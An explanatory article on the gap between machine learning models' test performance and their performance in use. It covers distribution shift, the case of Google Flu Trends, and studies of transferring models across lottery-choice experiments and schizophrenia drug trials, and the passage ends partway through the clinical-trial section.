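# Why machine learning models that do well in tests often disappoint in use

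## What a laboratory test promises and how deployment can break it

Machine learning uses past cases to make predictions. A developer collects examples with a known outcome, such as loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay, and a computer searches for a formula that links the facts about each borrower to what happened. The formula is the model, the facts are its features, and the search is training. Banks, hospitals, courts and governments use such models to help decide who gets money, treatment or release. Before they do, somebody has to show that the model works, usually by testing it on past cases that were not used in training. Models that pass such tests often make more mistakes in use than they did in the test. The deployment gap is the difference between a model's error in use and its error in the test that justified using it.

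### The held-out test

Testing a model on the cases it was trained on would prove little, because a flexible enough formula can reproduce all of them, including their random quirks, and still fail on the next case. This failure is called overfitting. To guard against it, developers split their data at random, train the model on one part and measure its errors on the other, which is called the held-out test. Moritz Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) treats this split as the one trick the whole field depends on. A public test set on which many teams compete is called a benchmark, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant method for evaluating models.

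*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default. In an invented held-out test of 1,000 past borrowers, 70 of the 700 in Oxfords (10%) defaulted, as did 180 of the 300 in sneakers (60%). The lender adopts a decision rule, a formula that turns a person's observed features into a decision about them. This rule refuses anyone in sneakers and lends to everyone else. It is wrong about the 70 defaulters in Oxfords and the 120 people in sneakers who repaid, so its error rate is 19%.

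That figure can be used to estimate the error on future applicants, on the large assumption that they come from the same distribution, meaning that each combination of footwear and repayment occurs with the same underlying frequency. If so, the error over a great many of them will very probably lie between 16.6% and 21.4%. The margin reflects only the limited size of the sample. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no theory of why shoes predict repayment.

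The calculation also requires that the lender did not use the test cases to choose the rule. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course handbook, describes a hypothetical student with 900 training items and 100 test items, whose new method gets 64% right against 68% for an existing one. The student is tempted to change a setting and test again. But the gap is only four items, and chance alone typically moves such a score by about five, so after a few rounds of adjustment the new method can easily score higher without being better. The handbook advises tuning on separate data and, ideally, using the test data once.

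This kind of overfitting seems to do less harm than one would expect. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found no evidence of it from repeated use of test sets, but did find that scores were very sensitive to small changes in the test data. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedures closely, yet the scores of existing models fell by 3% to 15%. Neither sampling error nor tuning to the old test appeared to explain the drop, which leaves subtle differences in the photographs as the remaining explanation. Hardt's essay adds that the ranking of models carries over well from one dataset to another, while their accuracy does not. A reliable ranking is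 enough for a researcher choosing between designs, but not for a lender, whose losses depend on the accuracy of the model it uses.

A random split also cannot expose a flaw that the training and test data share. The textbook chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and, short of healthy volunteers, took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet. The healthy samples in any held-out portion would also have come from students, so the classifier would have scored well there too.

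### What counts as error

A loss function assigns each mistake a number according to how bad it is, whereas an error rate counts all mistakes equally. Training is a search for the formula with the lowest average loss. When the prediction is an amount, a common loss is the square of the miss. Suppose the lender sets credit limits for four customers and misses the right figure by $10, $10, $10 and $50. The squared losses are 100, 100, 100 and 2,500, with a mean of 700. The square root of that mean, called the root mean squared error, is in dollars again, at about $26. It is higher than the average miss of $20 because squaring gives extra weight to the one large mistake.

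For yes-or-no predictions, different measures capture different kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives (here, defaulters) that the model catches: 180 of 250, or 72%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are positives: 180 of 300, or 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of negatives that the model correctly passes. The footwear rule passes 630 of the 750 who repaid, or 84%, so its balanced accuracy is 78%. Averaging the two keeps a model from scoring well just by always predicting the more common outcome. A lender who approved everybody would be right 75% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

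Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 50 applicants in 1,000 were going to default, and the rule still caught 72% of them and passed 84% of the rest, it would flag 36 defaulters and 152 people who would have repaid. The positive predictive value would drop from 60% to 19%.

Many models produce a risk score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. Researchers often evaluate such models by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model that predicts loan default gives two defaulters scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three repayers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and the defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing would give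 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where half the applicants wear sneakers. People in Oxfords still default 10% of the time and people in sneakers 60%, so only the mix of applicants has changed. This is called covariate shift, in which the frequency of the inputs changes but their relation to the outcome doesn't. The error rate still rises from 19% to 25%, because the rule is wrong about 40% of people in sneakers but only 10% of people in Oxfords, and a larger share of the new applicants wear sneakers.

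Suppose instead that a recession among office workers in the original town doubles the default rate among people in Oxfords to 20%. The mix of shoes stays the same, but the risk associated with Oxfords has changed. This is conditional shift, which the textbook chapter calls concept shift. The error in that town rises to 26%.

Covariate shift and conditional shift need different remedies. Under covariate shift, the old records are still accurate for each kind of applicant, so the lender need only reweight them, giving more weight to applicants in sneakers and less to those in Oxfords. Reweighting the old test results gives the correct 25% before the new branch makes any loans. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, the calculation requires only the new applicants' features, not their outcomes, though it fails for kinds of applicant who never appeared in the old data. Under conditional shift,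 the old records are wrong about applicants in Oxfords, so the lender has to collect new outcomes.

The new town and the recession would have been the same without the model, so these shifts are exogenous. A shift is endogenous when deploying the model causes it. In the textbook's version of the story, applicants learn that wearing sneakers gets them turned down for loans, and soon everyone wears Oxfords, though they are no more creditworthy than before. In the original town, the rule then flags nobody and misses all 250 defaulters, so its sensitivity falls from 72% to zero and its error rises to 25%. The applicants have engaged in strategic manipulation, or gaming, because they changed an observed feature to get a better decision without changing the quality the rule is meant to detect.

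More people now wear Oxfords, and the default rate among them has gone from 10% to 25%, so the relation between shoes and default has changed too. The change resembles covariate shift because its visible part is the increase in Oxfords. A lender who treated it as covariate shift and reweighted the old records would expect an error of 10%.

Endogenous shift, in which a deployed model changes the distribution it is meant to predict, can happen even when nobody games the model. For example, a lender who charges risky applicants a higher rate may push some of them into default. Prediction that causes such a shift is called performative prediction.

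### Splitting the gap into steps

Outside invented examples several things change at once. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. To divide such a loss between covariate and conditional shift, one has to vary the people while holding the relation fixed, and then the reverse. The difficulty is that the relation can be compared only for kinds of people who live in both states. So the method constructs a shared population, S, that gives most weight to people common in both. Write P for West Virginia, Q for Maryland, and L(a, b) for the model's average loss when the people come from a and the relation between features and employment from b. Then:

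L(Q, Q) − L(P, P) = [L(S, P) − L(P, P)] + [L(S, Q) − L(S, P)] + [L(Q, Q) − L(S, Q)]

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the brackets always add up to the whole loss. The bracket L(S, Q) − L(S, P) is the conditional part, because it keeps the people fixed and changes the relation. If it is large, the developer probably needs new outcome data from Maryland, or better features. The other two brackets are covariate shift. L(S, P) − L(P, P) is large when Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, and reweighting may help. L(Q, Q) − L(S, Q) is large when the model does badly on people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia, and the remedy is to collect data on them.

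The same accounting covers the whole deployment gap. Suppose the lender moves to the new town during the recession, where 500 applicants wear Oxfords and default at a rate of 20%, and 500 wear sneakers and default at 60%. The applicants then find out that the model takes their shoes into account. Finally, loan officers overrule the model and refuse 100 people on their own judgement, 70 of whom would have defaulted. Error in use now means the error of the officers' decisions.

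| Situation | Error | Step from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 19% | |
| All past borrowers of the same kind | 19% | Overfitting to the sample: 0 |
| New town in a recession, behaviour unchanged | 30% | Different people and a later time: +11 |
| The same applicants, all in Oxfords | 40% | People responding to the rule: +10 |
| Decisions by the loan officers | 36% | The way the output is used: −4 |

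The deployment gap is 17 points. Overfitting adds nothing to it here only because we assume the 1,000 test cases are perfectly representative. The officers' contribution is negative because their judgement narrowed the gap, though it could just as easily have widened it.

The size of each step depends on the order. If the applicants in the original town had changed their shoes before the lender moved, the error would have risen from 19% to 25%, and the new town and the recession would then have taken it to 40%. Gaming would account for 6 points instead of 10, and the change of people and time for 15 instead of 11, although the start and end points are the same. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the example, that gives 8 points to gaming and 13 to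 the change of people and time. The average is a fair convention, but it does not reveal a true share for each factor. It also requires an error figure for every combination of changes, and a lender who knows only the 19% and the 36% does not have those figures.

### The argument of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (October 2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight focus on how people respond to the rule. Their conclusion begins with a broader complaint about machine learning as most practitioners use it, with large amounts of data, flexible functions and few assumptions about how the data come about. They write that a central problem with this approach is that it "often performs better in the lab than when implemented". They cite Lazer and colleagues' 2014 study of Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza from web searches, and Andrews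 and colleagues' 2023 study of how well economic models, including models of choices between lotteries, carry over to new settings.

Björkegren and colleagues single out strategic manipulation as one cause of failure in deployment and argue that, unlike the others, it is predictable. Using a feature in a decision rule gives people a reason to change it, and they will change it more when the benefit is greater and the cost is lower. The designer sets the benefit by choosing the rule, and can try to measure the cost. Björkegren and colleagues object that most systems treat manipulation as generic covariate shift and retrain after the damage is done, when a designer could have allowed for it beforehand.

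The two cited studies bear on the general claim that models perform worse outside the lab, but neither is evidence of manipulation. People who typed their symptoms into Google had nothing to gain from a higher flu estimate, and no model was deciding anything about the people who chose between lotteries. A reader could accept the general claim and still doubt that manipulation explains much of the drop in performance.

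The two claims therefore need separate evidence. Comparing error in the test with error in use is enough to support the general claim, whatever the cause. Showing that manipulation is to blame requires comparing similar people over the same period, some with a reason and the means to game the rule and some without, so that a new town or a recession can't explain the difference between the groups. Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment in Kenya to get this kind of evidence.

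## Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the first failure that Björkegren and colleagues cite, was a public website that ran from November 2008 to August 2015. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already tracked flu through a network of doctors, who report each week what share of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC's figures came out one to two weeks late, but Google could estimate the same share from searches in about a day. Because searchers had no reason to game the model, the case shows how far a model can go wrong without manipulation.

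### Fifty million searches and four winters

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, explains how they built the system. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches by week and place. They used these shares to predict the CDC's weekly flu figures for nine regions over 128 weeks, or 1,152 data points. A program tested each search on its own as a predictor of flu in every region, which meant fitting 450 million models. It ranked the searches by how closely their predictions matched the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting. The team then tried pooling different numbers of the top-ranked searches and found that the top 45 gave the best predictions.

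A single equation turned the pool into an estimate:

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + ε

Here I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the pool's share of all searches, α is a number fitted to the data and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. For percentages this small, if α is 1, doubling the number of flu searches about doubles the estimate of flu. The equation has no term for the time of year or for recent CDC figures, so it could not correct the estimate if the searches were misleading.

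With so many candidates, some will match a short record by luck. Suppose the flu record consisted of 20 independent rises and falls. A search whose volume moved at random would match all 20 about once in a million tries, so about 48 of the 50 million would match perfectly by chance. The CDC's 1,152 points would have ruled out such flukes if they had been independent. But they were far from independent, because each week's flu level resembles the last, the regions tend to have their epidemics at around the same time, and the 128 weeks covered only four winters. Any search that peaked every winter therefore had a good chance of scoring well. "High school basketball" made the top 100, "oscar nominations" came 81st, and 19 of the 55 searches just below the cut-off had nothing to do with flu.

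David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani published the best-known critique of the system in *Science* in March 2014. They describe the developers as weeding out the basketball searches and argue that the need to do so should have been a warning of overfitting. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, nobody removed the searches by hand; they ranked below the cut-off. Obviously irrelevant searches are a smaller problem than those that seem related to flu. In *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer told Live Science that the system was "part flu detector, and part winter detector", and that a search for "fever" may look like a sign of flu but reflect some other seasonal illness.

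Ginsberg and colleagues set aside 42 later weeks in each region for testing, which is stricter than a random split because the model had to predict forwards in time. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But those weeks contained just one more ordinary winter, so a model that was good at detecting winter rather than flu would also have passed.

### The pandemic it missed

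A new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States in spring 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with reports from doctors and hospitals. In the pandemic's first wave, Google's model detected only about 3% of the illness above the normal level for the time of year.

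*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected given the amount of illness, though searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures closely. The season may also have mattered, since people may search differently when they fall ill in summer, and Ginsberg and colleagues had fitted the model only to weeks in the flu season. The pandemic was an exogenous shift, since Google's model did not cause it, and it changed the relationship between search volume and illness.

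Correlation, the usual measure of success, hid much of the model's failure. Olson and colleagues found that its national estimates for the first wave had a squared correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures. Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size, so a model that always reported a tenth of the true level would have a correlation of 1. The result can also depend heavily on which weeks are included. Cook and colleagues counted the wave from a month earlier, left out two weeks of intense news coverage, and got a correlation of only 0.29 for the same model.

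Google launched a new version in September 2009, fitted to the old data plus data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 searches, and 72% of them contained the word "flu", compared with 14% before. Searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the search volume, up from 8%. These changes made the model better at following the pandemic, but probably also more sensitive to anything that made healthy people look up flu.

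### Too high for two years

The new version tracked the autumn wave well nationally, and Google left it in place for four years. According to the *Science* article, from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013 its estimates were above the CDC's in 100 of 108 weeks. *Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 paper by Copeland, Romano and other Google engineers, describes the worst of these overestimates. For the week starting 13 January 2013, the model estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

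Lazer and his co-authors tested how well they could predict each week's flu level without Google, using the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. The mean absolute error, or average size of the miss in percentage points, was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for these predictions. Combining Google Flu Trends with the CDC data reduced the error to 0.232.

Old official data did so well because flu levels usually change slowly, and because each new CDC report corrects the forecast with a new measurement of the quantity it is meant to predict. In the week of 13 January, repeating the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier, 4.65%, would have missed by 0.13 percentage points, while Google missed by 6.04. Flu levels were steady over that fortnight, but even a week earlier, when they had been falling fast, the same method would have missed by only 1.74 points, against Google's 5.78.

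Google's errors also followed a pattern, so one could use them to correct later estimates. Two weeks before 13 January the model had been 3.97 points too high. Subtracting that from its new estimate of 10.56% gives 6.59%, which removes about two-thirds of the error. In a follow-up on the next season, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, set out a model that does this systematically. Write F for the CDC's figure, G for Google's estimate and t for the week:

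F(t) = a + b₁G(t) + b₂F(t−2) + b₃[G(t−2) − F(t−2)] + b₄[G(t−3) − F(t−3)] + an adjustment for the week of the year

The terms in brackets are Google's most recent known errors. The coefficients are fitted to past data and determine how much weight to give the searches, the last official figure and the recent errors.

Google trained its model on CDC data and then ran it through the season without any further CDC data, as the Google engineer Stefansen (2014) confirmed in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. The *Science* article calls the underlying mistake "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional measurement when it should add to it. This criticism fits the system's design better than its designers' stated aims, because Ginsberg and colleagues had written that the system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance.

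### How a search engine can produce flu searches

The second explanation in the *Science* article is "algorithm dynamics". Google's engineers constantly changed the search engine to improve the commercial service, and people changed how they used it. There were 86 reported changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone. Two changes looked especially relevant. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone looking up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses.

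A hypothetical city shows how this could inflate an estimate. In one week, 1,000 people have flu, each searches for "flu symptoms" once, and the city makes 100,000 searches in total, so Q is 1%. Google then introduces the suggestions, and 400 of the 1,000 also click through to a search for flu treatments. If that search is in the model's pool, Q rises to 1,400 out of 100,400, or 1.39%. Google then adds the diagnoses, and 300 people with ordinary colds who search for "cough" see flu listed as a possibility and look up how to tell a cold from flu. If the pool also includes that search, Q reaches 1.69%. The number of people with flu has not changed, but with α at 1 the model's estimate has risen by nearly 70%. The effect can also reinforce itself, since Google usually bases its suggestions on what other people have searched for.

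Lazer and his co-authors had some evidence that this happened. They used Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches that follow a given curve, and found that searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu closely tracked the model's errors. Those are the searches that the two changes were likely to encourage.

"The Parable of Google Flu" calls changes of this kind "blue team" dynamics, because the company that runs the service causes them. "Red team" dynamics occur when the people under observation manipulate the data for their own ends. For example, political campaigns that know journalists watch Twitter push their candidate up its list of trending topics. The paper says that red-team manipulation did not appear to be a problem for Google Flu Trends. It also describes search behaviour as partly "endogenous", meaning that Google shapes it. As a cause of the deployment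 gap, however, the change was exogenous, because Google would have changed its search engine whether or not it had a flu model.

### Headlines or search suggestions

Copeland and colleagues blamed news coverage for the error. The 2012–13 season was early and severe, New York State declared a public health emergency, and worried people who were not ill looked up flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic could have this effect. Google had a filter for sudden spikes in searches, but its designers had expected news-driven spikes to last three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season.

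Lazer and colleagues replied in their follow-up that the model was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before those headlines. That error had attracted less notice because there was less flu, so the miss was smaller in percentage points. They added that the 2009 version had coped with the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and with swine flu. But its good performance in those periods was not a real test, because Google had fitted it to data from both. Cook and colleagues had also left two weeks at the start of the swine flu outbreak out of their evaluation because of "tremendous media attention".

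News coverage probably contributed to the peak in 2013, but it does not explain the overestimates of the year before. Copeland and colleagues at Google report that refitting the model to data from 2003 to 2012 would have lowered the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 from 10.56% to 8.21%. That removes about two-fifths of the error, so part of the drift was probably visible before the January panic. Google introduced suggested searches two months before the long run of overestimates began, which fits this timing. The displayed diagnoses fit less well, because Google announced them only after the large error of January 2012.

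A proper test would compare searches that Google had begun to promote with similar searches that it had not, before and after each change, while allowing for news coverage. Outsiders could not do this because Google never published the list of searches the model used. The few examples it released appeared misleading, and Google Correlate did not return them. Outsiders could not check whether the model used searches for flu treatments, so the case for algorithm dynamics remains circumstantial. Google had a reason to keep the list secret. When the service launched in 2008, the New York Times printed one of the searches, and Copeland and colleagues say traffic on it rose immediately. That does not explain why Google also withheld the data on news coverage that it used in its repair.

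### Repair and closure

For the 2013–14 season, Google reduced the influence of searches that surged with news coverage and changed how it fitted the model. The estimates fell, but Lazer and colleagues found that they were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Their mean absolute error was 0.211, barely better than the 0.233 for estimates based only on old CDC data and the time of year. Adding Google's recent errors to the calculation lowered it to 0.085. The national data covered only 30 weeks, so that improvement could have been chance, but it was statistically significant across the regions.

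Working outside Google, Santillana (2014) proposed a method that chooses its search terms automatically and refits itself every week as new CDC data arrive. In October 2014 Google launched a version that also used CDC figures during the flu season. Google closed the public site in August 2015 and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would instead give search data to research partners, including the CDC. It told MobiHealthNews, in *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

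*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) is the most thorough defence of the system. It points out that critics had compared Google's estimates with final CDC figures, although some doctors report late and the CDC revises its numbers for weeks. During a season, officials have only the first, partial figures. Even those were more accurate than Google's estimates, whose mean squared error was about 2.5 times as large, leaving out 2012–13. But Google's estimates arrived at least a week sooner, so the fairer comparison is with predictions from the official data available at the time.

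For that comparison they corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of official and Google figures, which Google could have used all along. The correction cut mean squared error by 44% overall, making it lower than that of a forecast from official data alone. In 2012–13 it cut the error by 89%, although official data alone would still have done better that season. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts for the next one to four weeks reduced the forecasts' error by about a fifth.

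Other tests also support using searches as a supplement. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) found that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels lowered the error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) found that internet data improved the short-term forecasts of an already good model, but did little for its predictions of when the season would peak and how high.

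### Search data in 2025 and 2026

Flu forecasting now relies less on search data, and its target has changed. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) describes hospital admissions for flu as the current gold-standard target in FluSight, the CDC's forecasting challenge. The models it compares learn from past records of flu-like illness and hospital admissions.

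Researchers who still try search data get mixed results. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (November 2025) compared searches in England in the winter of 2023–24 with a survey of symptoms in the community. The two series had similar growth rates and their peaks matched in timing and shape, but they were on different scales. For Covid-19 admissions in the United States, *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that including searches improved forecasts slightly while admissions were rising but made them worse at the peak and during the decline. The researchers left searches out of the final model, partly because Google Trends, the company's public source of search data, had no official way to download data automatically and the unofficial tools were too slow for real-time use.

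## Models moved to new groups of people: lottery choices and schizophrenia trials

Google's flu model went wrong as conditions changed over the years. A model can also go wrong on its first day of use, if it is applied to people unlike those in its training data. Researchers can measure the lost accuracy by training a model on one study and testing it on another. Two projects did this with unusually many studies, one using choices about gambles and the other using drug trials. They measure the part of the deployment gap that comes from moving a model to different people in different circumstances. The participants had no reason to game a model, since none was making decisions about them, and neither project could measure how doctors and officials use a model's output.

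### Predicting what a gamble is worth

Suppose a lottery ticket pays $10 or nothing on the toss of a coin. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they would find just as good as the ticket. A cautious person might say $3. The second study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023), compares ways of predicting these amounts. The data come from 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, in 14 experimental economics papers. One paper, covering 30 countries, supplied 30 of the pools. The average pool has about 2,750 answers.

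Two of the methods come from economic theory. Expected utility theory assumes that people attach a value to each prize and average those values according to the probabilities. The version tested here has one adjustable number, which sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Cumulative prospect theory adds the idea that people distort probabilities. If a ticket pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its value is

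w(p) · v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) · v(z₂)

Here v converts money into subjective value, and w converts the probability into the weight that people give it. Four adjustable numbers set the shapes of v and w. The predicted certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount of money with the same subjective value as the ticket.

The other two are general-purpose machine learning methods. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, to sort the lotteries into groups, and predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression bases its prediction mainly on the most similar lotteries in the training data.

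Andrews and colleagues first tested the methods within each pool using cross-validation, a conventional procedure. They split the pool's answers at random into ten parts, trained each method on nine, measured its error on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Both machine learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 pools, though not by much. On average, the error of cumulative prospect theory was 1.06 times the forest's, and that of expected utility was 1.21 times.

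### Three measures of transfer

Write e(A, B) for the error of a method that was trained on pool A and then predicts the answers in pool B. The error is the root mean squared error, in dollars. Andrews and colleagues define three measures:

transfer error = e(A, B)

normalized transfer error = e(A, B) / the lowest e(B, B) that any of the methods achieves

transfer deterioration = e(A, B) / e(B, B), using the same method above and below the line

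Suppose prospect theory, trained on a French pool, predicts the answers of a Peruvian pool with an error of $9. When it is fitted to the Peruvian answers instead, its error is $6, and the forest, which fits them best, has an error of $5. The transfer error is $9, the normalized transfer error is 9/5 = 1.8, and the transfer deterioration is 9/6 = 1.5.

Raw transfer error is large for any method in pools where the prizes are large or participants disagree about the same lottery. Normalizing removes most of this effect and shows how far a method falls short of what was achievable. Transfer deterioration measures how much a user would gain by collecting local data and refitting the same method. It is a poor guide to whether the method is good, because a method that is equally bad everywhere has a deterioration of 1.

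With 44 pools, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to pick one for training and another for testing. Andrews and colleagues calculated the error for every pair and used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a forecast interval for the error on a new, 45th pool. This assumes that the pools are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could as easily have been any of the others. The error on the new pool is then like a random draw from the errors for the 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs that 45 pools would give.

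The researcher has seen only 1,892 of those pairs, and 90% of them lie inside the interval. Even if every unseen pair lay outside it, the interval would contain 0.9 × 1,892 / 1,980 = 86% of all the pairs. The 2023 version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* used a looser proof and guaranteed only 81% for the same interval. The March 2025 version raised the guarantee to 86% and renamed the normalized transfer error "transfer shortfall".

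### The ranking reverses

| Method | Average error within a pool (forest = 1) | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The last two columns show the 81% intervals. The intervals start at about the same place because each method's best transfers were nearly perfect, but their upper ends differ. There, the forest's error was more than six times the best achievable, while prospect theory's was less than three times. Expected utility had the lowest upper limit, although it was the least accurate of the three within a pool. This is an exception to Hardt's observation that rankings of models usually stay the same when the dataset changes.

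The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two were close. But it was rarely much better and sometimes far worse, with an error up to 33 times as large. An average over pairs would not show this, and it matters a great deal to a user who intends to move a model only once.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption because it rules out trends over time and fails if researchers tend to run experiments in places unlike those where people will use the model. Andrews and colleagues therefore also let certain kinds of pool be more common among future pools than among past ones. However large they made the imbalance, the worst-case upper limit stayed lower for prospect theory than for the forest. One paper had supplied most of the original 44 pools, but the economic theories also kept their advantage when each of the 14 papers counted as a single pool.

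### The same lotteries in thirty countries

The forest may have overfitted by learning quirks of one group of people that the next group didn't share. For example, participants in one country might avoid lotteries with an unlucky digit in the prize, a habit that a forest could learn but the economic theories could not.

In the 30-country study, participants in 29 countries priced the same set of lotteries, and those in the other country priced most of that set. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on this study's data alone, the methods' transfer errors were indistinguishable. Normalized errors still differed slightly, but none of the intervals reached much above 1.3. If the forest had been learning national quirks, it should have done badly here too. Prospect theory is also more flexible than it looks, since its four numbers can approximate many different patterns of answers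 to two-prize lotteries.

The 2025 version adds the opposite experiment, in which only the lotteries change. It combines the answers from all 30 countries and treats each of the 24 lotteries they share as a separate pool, so a method trains on one lottery and predicts the price of another. The economic theories won by even more than in the original comparison.

So the forest did badly because of covariate shift, here a change in which lotteries people were asked about. A conditional shift, in which people in another country value the same lottery differently, hurts every method in much the same way, because each was fitted to the old values. A new lottery instead requires extrapolation. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a tree and an expected utility model, each fitted to the single observation that people value a coin toss for $10 or nothing at $3. The next lottery pays $20 with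 a probability of one in ten and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree predicts $3 again, which is $8 too low. Expected utility predicts just under $11, since the theory implies that a lottery paying at least $10 must be worth at least $10.

The researchers checked this explanation by trying to predict how much worse the forest would do than prospect theory, using only descriptions of the lotteries and no data on how people priced them. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than guessing the average every time. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training pool. In three pools it did not, and a forest trained on only one pair of prizes has no information about what happens when the prizes change. When the forest trained on one of those pools, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, against 1.4 times elsewhere.

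A random held-out test cannot reveal this weakness, because it uses the same lotteries as the training data. Neither reweighting the old data nor collecting more answers from the same pool can make up for lotteries that are missing from it. Andrews and colleagues found that choosing the machine learning settings by cross-validation within the training pool made transfer worse than leaving them at their defaults. More varied training data did help, and using three training pools instead of one shrank the forest's interval considerably, though the economic theories still did better.

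Another possible fix is to build the theory into the flexible method. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network that trains first on artificial data generated by an economic model and then on real data. The network did substantially better at pricing financial options than either the economic model or purely data-driven methods.

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) adds language models to the comparison on certainty equivalents. It measures how flexible each method is and how well it fits 4,459 answers from one published experiment, but not how well it transfers to new pools. It also warns that the answers may have been in the language models' training data, because they are public. A transfer test would have the same problem, since data from a pool that is new to the researcher may also have been used to train the language model.

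### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia and not others, and doctors cannot tell in advance who will benefit. Machine learning might help if it could predict a patient's outcome from information available at the start of treatment. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested whether models that predict outcomes in one clinical trial also do so in others. They registered their plan in August 2016, before they had access to the data.

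The schizophrenia study used five international trials, all funded by the drug company Janssen. Each trial randomly assigned patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Together they had 1,513 patients with four-week results. The model predicted remission, meaning that the main symptoms had become mild or absent. It could use 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and treatment. The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors and drops many of them.

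Chekroud and colleagues tested the model in four ways. They scored it on the patients it had trained on, then by cross-validation within each trial, and then on each of the other trials. Lastly, they trained it on four trials combined and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each trial left out in turn. This last method, called leave-one-study-out testing, shows whether variety in the training data helps. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5.

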